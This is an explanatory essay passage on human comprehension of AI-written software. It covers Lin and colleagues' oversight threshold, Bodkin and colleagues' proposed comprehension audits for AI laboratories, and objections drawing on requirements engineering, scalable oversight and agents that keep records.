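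Software developers should be able to reason about a program's assumptions, the ways it can fail and the intent behind its design, but they don't need to remember syntax. An organisation would test this by taking away their AI tools and asking them to find a planted bug, trace the causes of an incident, or explain the reasons for an extension before writing it.

Lin and colleagues include intent but don't separate it from mechanism. Some of their checks would be better than others at revealing that a developer has lost track of a program's purpose. A developer can find a planted bug without knowing who wants the program. Asking the developer to explain the reasons for an extension is a better test, provided the reasons go beyond the code.

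The word "threshold" reflects a claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because AI help, while it is available, hides the gaps in people's understanding until something unusual happens and they can't cope. Lin and colleagues give no measurements of such a collapse. A sudden loss is plausible for a single rule, since a pharmacist either knows that the 25-day limit is there to prevent stockpiles or doesn't. But in a system with hundreds of rules, people would probably lose track of the reasons one at a time, with no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

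They also say that an organisation that can't keep its overseers above the threshold should redesign the work, narrow their roles, or give the responsibility to somebody with real control. By this standard, the clinic shouldn't blame its manager for the missing reminders if it never gave the manager a practical way to learn who the program leaves out.

### What comprehension audits would test

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for AI laboratories, the comprehension audit, in which experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. The auditors would preferably come from outside the company, but would have long-term access to its code and documents. They might choose an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. A piece may include hundreds of commits across many pull requests.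 The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, however much of it agents did.

The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last 90 minutes. The contributors get too little notice to catch up on what they don't know. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must have an adequate answer. How much they need to know depends on the subject:

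| Tier | Subjects | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team worked | A thorough understanding, including the reasons for important decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results and how the team got them |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field in general understands |

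The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing that work. The laboratory also holds back every release that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The contributors can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a failure, which gives staff less reason to hide what they don't know.

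Auditors grade five subjects, and purpose is not one of them. The rubric comes closest to purpose where contributors must justify design decisions, identify assumptions, and compare what the team delivered with the specification. In the terms used for the pharmacy, an audit covers the program, its specification and much of the rationale, but not necessarily the requirement.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional case, written with an AI model's help. A team has a program that trains models with many different settings, gives each model a combined score for accuracy, safety and regression tests (which check that old abilities still work), and sends the best one to other teams. The team leader explains convincingly why they use one combined score. When an auditor asks about runs that stop early, the leader says the program leaves them out, but it actually replaces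 their missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

Suppose the three scores count equally and a missing safety score is replaced with the median, 70. A run that stopped before its safety test, with 95 for accuracy and 90 for regression, would average 85. It would rank above a completed run with scores of 80 and 82 and a safety score of 90, which averages 84. The other teams could then receive a model that never went through the safety test.

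The team rightly fails the audit because nobody in the meeting knew how the code behaved. But in the published exchange, the auditor doesn't ask what the other teams need the model for, or whether a combined score in which high accuracy can make up for low safety suits that use. A team that knew about the median but had never considered those questions might well have passed.

In another fictional case, an engineer gets an odd test result, reruns the test, and reports only the second result without being able to justify leaving out the first. The engineer passes because Bodkin and colleagues don't treat errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. This keeps the meaning of a failure clear, but a team could also pass while wrongly believing that its factual quiz measures honesty, the sort of mistake that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

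Auditors could add questions about purpose without making the meeting much longer. They might ask who will rely on an evaluation and what change in the model would make the evaluation useless. The answers would be harder to grade than answers about the code. Auditors can check a statement about the code against the code, but to check a statement about purpose they would have to ask the people who wanted the work, who may disagree with each other or may have left the team to decide the purpose.

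Bodkin and colleagues know of no laboratory that requires anything like this, and they propose starting with a pilot of 22 audits. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about seven staff hours per audit, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. If a tenth of the laboratory's work would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only a twentieth would fail, it would take 45 audits to have the same chance.

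The estimate leaves out lost output, which is probably the audits' largest burden. Because an audit could come at any time, staff would have to understand all their agents' important work, including the large majority that auditors never examine, and they would finish less of it. Bodkin and colleagues welcome this because it would counter the pressure to delegate. They also recognise that competing laboratories would be tempted to weaken the audits, and would like regulators eventually to require them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

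### Objections to treating it as separate

A requirements engineer could reasonably object that losing track of purpose is an ordinary requirements failure. Most of the staff on large projects in the 1980s knew too little about what their software was for, even though people wrote every line. The best-documented disasters involved no AI, and aviation already has rules for tracing code back to the reasons for it. Giving the problem a new name might only distract people from remedies that have worked for decades.

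The objection is right about the kind of fault and about the remedies, but an old fault can still be different from both unexplained code and misaligned AI. Agents may change how often it occurs. In an afternoon, an agent can settle a hundred points like the one about moved appointments without asking anybody. No one has measured whether people discuss purposes less as a result, so the claim that agents make the problem worse is plausible but unproven.

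Researchers in AI safety might object instead that the problem reduces to scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person needs to judge only a point that decides the argument. Other methods divide a large task into parts small enough for a person to check. If such methods worked well, an AI system could warn the pharmacy that larger packs had made its rule ineffective, and nobody would have to remember the reason for the rule.

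These methods could help a great deal, especially where people are short of time. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. But Bowkis and colleagues note that existing methods still assume a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. Two AI systems could debate whether the refill rule still limits patients to 100 surplus tablets, and a pharmacist could follow the argument. If no evidence survives of why the pharmacy adopted the rule, no debate can establish whether it was worried about stockpiles or about the insurer's bills. Somebody at the pharmacy would have to decide what it wants now, because scalable oversight depends on people to supply the standard.

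A more optimistic objection is that people who no longer write code will pay more attention to what it is for. Programmers used to spend much of their time on details that had nothing to do with the customer. Now a clinic's manager, who knows what a program is for, can request it directly instead of explaining the purpose to a programmer who might misunderstand it. The developer of ShellSyntaxTree, who rarely reads its code, spends the time on specifications and on finding cases that break them.

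This may well be true of small systems that people build for their own use. It is less certain when people use the time they save to build more. Suppose a change used to take an engineer ten hours, including one spent finding out what people wanted. If the engineer now makes eight times as many changes in the same time, each gets 75 minutes. If instructing the agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, 45 minutes remain for finding out what people want, 15 fewer than before. A better agent could leave more than an hour for this, but only if the engineer doesn't use the spare time to make more changes.

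Lin and colleagues suggest that AI tools could encourage this simply by asking users for their intent, constraints and main assumptions before producing anything. They warn that people under pressure to work fast will soon type the same few words every time, so they recommend asking only when the task is new, uncertain or important, and fitting the questions to the task.

The hardest objection to answer is that agents may preserve people's intent better than staff do. Employees forget, misremember and leave, while an agent can reread every saved conversation before each change. Even if nobody at the pharmacy remembers the limit of 100 tablets, an agent could find it in an old conversation and bring it up when the larger packs arrive, so the fault wouldn't go unnoticed.

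Agents may already be better than most teams at keeping and consulting records. A pharmacy with such an agent would have much less to fear from a forgotten purpose, and would have to worry mainly about whether the agent is accurate and honest. That problem is more familiar, but people who have forgotten the purpose can't easily tell whether the agent is repeating what a pharmacist once said or a guess that an earlier agent wrote down. If thousands of pharmacies use the same model, it may also misread similar records in the same way at all of them.

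An old conversation also shows only what people wanted at the time. A good agent would ask whether they still want it, and somebody would need to know enough about the pharmacy's patients to give a sensible answer. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar demand. When a contributor leaves a laboratory, the people who continue that person's work would have to show that they understand it, within about two months for an important system. They could learn it from an agent beforehand, but they would have to answer the auditors' questions themselves in the meeting.
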